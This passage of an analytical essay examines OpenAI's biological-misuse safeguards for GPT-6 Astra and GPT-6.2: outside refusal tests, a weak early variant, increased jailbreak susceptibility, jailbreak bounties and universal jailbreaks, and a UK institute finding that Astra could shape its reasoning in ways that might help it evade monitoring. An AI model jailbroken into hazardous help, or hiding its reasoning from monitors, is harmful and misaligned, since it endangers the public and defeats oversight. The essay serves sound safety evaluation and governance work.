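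Which system is better overall depends on the ratio of benign to hazardous requests. If benign biology requests outnumber hazardous ones by 1,000 to one, then for every 1,000 hazardous requests, Astra would refuse 167 more of them than Sol, but also 37,000 more benign ones. Questions on a test like this are probably harder to classify than everyday ones, so the number of extra benign refusals is likely to be lower in practice.

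Astra also has room to improve. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio wrote that the best systems correctly refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Astra closed about two thirds of the gap.

Astra's 82.9% is also far below its 99.8% on OpenAI's own test of severe requests, even though OpenAI tested the model without its monitor. OpenAI judges responses against its own policy, while SecureBio decides for itself what a system should refuse, so OpenAI may have meant to allow some of the answers that lowered Astra's score. SecureBio has also noted that the answers its test doesn't count as refusals vary in risk. The score therefore doesn't show that Astra gives dangerous help 17% of the time.

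The disagreement still matters in deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. A company can score almost perfectly against its own policy even if the policy allows too much. An outside test with different questions can expose that problem, but someone has to decide which policy is right.

### The weakness in GPT-6.2

SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. In that time, it found that an early variant refused only 2.1% of one class of hazardous request when the biology classifiers were switched off. OpenAI replaced that variant.

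| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| October 26 | SecureBio received access |
| October 30 | It gave OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | It received updated versions |
| November 13 | It delivered its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI released the model |

The full production safeguards blocked every such request throughout, so an ordinary user would not have received an answer on this test despite the early variant's weakness.

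Layering therefore worked as OpenAI intended, but it also made the weakness harder to find. Anyone testing only the finished product would have seen a 100% refusal rate and had no reason to suspect that the model itself contributed almost nothing to it. SecureBio found the problem because OpenAI let it switch off the outer layer. Outside testers need this kind of access to learn whether a system has several working layers or only one.

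The 2.1% figure slightly overstates how readily the model gave dangerous help, because in some cases the model replaced the hazardous part of the request with something harmless before continuing. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, but that a user might still be able to apply the advice to the hazardous version.

The repair raised the model's score on one test from 2.1% to 100% within a week. It may have restored the model's general tendency to refuse, or it may have corrected its behaviour on this class of request and little else. Testing the new version on related requests that OpenAI hadn't seen would help show which happened.

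OpenAI itself disclosed a second problem. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, so the company moved the boundary between the risky requests the models answer and those they refuse. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly and called the problem partly mitigated.

A model with a stricter boundary refuses a wider range of requests, but it can still be tricked, and tricks that worked before may still work. The change can still help, because an attacker then has to trick the model into giving help it would previously have given freely. It also hinders biologists who ask the same questions for good reasons.

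Both problems appeared within three months of the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described as its most robust frontier model. Good results for one model are therefore weak evidence about the refusals of the next. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected that most launches might need little new testing of safeguards, because it could reuse existing ones. This is reasonable for account bans or identity checks, which don't change with the model, but GPT-6.2 suggests that it is a poor assumption for behaviour that OpenAI has to train into each new model.

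### Bounties and government testers

Companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. OpenAI lists the results of public jailbreak bounties as one kind of evidence that its safeguards work. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made ChatGPT agent answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which helps keep a working jailbreak from spreading but also prevents others from learning much about the attempts.

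Anthropic has published more about its bounties. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of its filters without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. In Anthropic's public challenge on a later version in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first result showed only that the filters were difficult to break for the people who had tried.

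Bounties attract people with unusual skills and methods, but the reward affects who takes part. Someone who could sell a working jailbreak for more than a $25,000 prize has little financial reason to report it. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards work if the prize is large and many capable people compete.

Government institutes can test models without depending on a company's fees. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses while testing its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI also said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems it was using. The US finding is not direct evidence about biological safeguards.

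For GPT-6 Astra, the British institute's published tests were about whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. The institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute didn't directly test whether Astra evaded monitors, and it had too little time to finish its tests on longer tasks that involve using tools.

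These results illustrate how outside testing is limited when an institute can't delay a release and has to do what it can in the time the company gives it. OpenAI released Astra with part of this planned work unfinished, and its framework requires third-party tests of safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a launch needs them and good testers are available. The results don't show that a person could more easily misuse Astra for biology, because OpenAI's misuse monitor examines the conversation and the model's internal activity.

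### If a rival releases an unprotected model

OpenAI's safeguards can do only so much if another company sells a similar model without them. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. It can do this only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
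- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard is justified only if it prevents harm. If an attacker can already get the same help from an unprotected model, refusing to give it in ChatGPT prevents almost no harm but still slows down vaccine researchers. Strict rules could also drive legitimate customers to the rival, leaving fewer people on a service that is monitored for misuse. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change, which would let outsiders object.

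But the condition of "the same help" is hard to meet, and High covers a wide range of ability. Suppose 100 people want to cause harm, and an unprotected rival model gives each of them a 1% chance of success. If an unprotected Astra would give them a 3% chance, removing its safeguards would raise the expected number of successes from one to three. Both models would be High, and the clause could apply if OpenAI misjudged the difference between them. OpenAI would need to compare how much the two models help people, which is what researchers find hardest to measure.

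The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it doesn't specify a margin. Suppose one company blocks 95% of hazardous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 50%. The first company could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If other companies had similar rules, the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them, and each could lower its safeguards to just above that level while accurately claiming to be more protective.

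OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals into account, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply when OpenAI lowers the level of protection it requires, but the framework does not require a public acknowledgement when the group weighs this baseline risk in an ordinary decision. A rival's carelessness could therefore make the group more willing to approve a launch without the public learning that the rival had influenced the decision.

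The best open-weight models may already be as capable as the first model OpenAI treated as High, so the situation the clause describes may be close. In the Astra system card, OpenAI does not say it has lowered its biology requirements for this reason. I think the clause would be much safer if an outside body had to agree that the rival's model offered equivalent help before OpenAI changed anything.

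### Can a company judge its own safeguards?

Whoever decides whether Astra's safeguards are sufficient has to understand the model, know how the protections can fail and see material that is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's staff are better placed to do this than almost anyone else. They can also fix a problem within days, as they did after SecureBio's first report on GPT-6.2.

The people who judge whether safeguards are sufficient work for a company that earns money when it releases a model and loses customers if a competitor releases one first. When the evidence is ambiguous and the standard is "sufficient", people under pressure to launch will tend to conclude that the safeguards meet it, even if they are acting honestly. The chief executive, who makes the final decision or chooses the person who does, is responsible for both the company's safety and its commercial success.

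Developers can reply that they have recently acted against their commercial interests. In August 2026, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its efforts to meet its own security standards. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

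Anthropic's pause is the clearer example of a developer holding back products because it isn't satisfied with its protections against misuse. But the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic will decide when the filters have improved enough. A company could make that judgement more credible by announcing in advance which tests the filters have to pass and letting outsiders run those tests.

OpenAI also says it doesn't want to be the only judge of whether its safeguards are sufficient. In a statement on AI policy, it called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. It also backed California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, and safeguards against biological threats made with AI. Its support makes such laws more likely but doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to block its next launch.

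Outside judgement also has problems. An assessor paid by the company may want to keep the contract, and a government may lack enough specialists or want to favour its own industry. An independent body would also need to see the full Safeguards Report, so more people would know how to defeat the protections. These problems are stronger reasons to choose the assessor carefully and limit who sees the report than to leave the decision entirely to the company, since OpenAI already shares some of its most sensitive scenarios with trusted outsiders and gives private testers special access to its safeguards.

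Independent assessors could check the pass marks before testing begins, repeat a sample of the most important tests with their own questions, and publish whether they agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. They wouldn't have to approve every update. OpenAI's leadership could still release the model over their objection, but the public would know it had done so.
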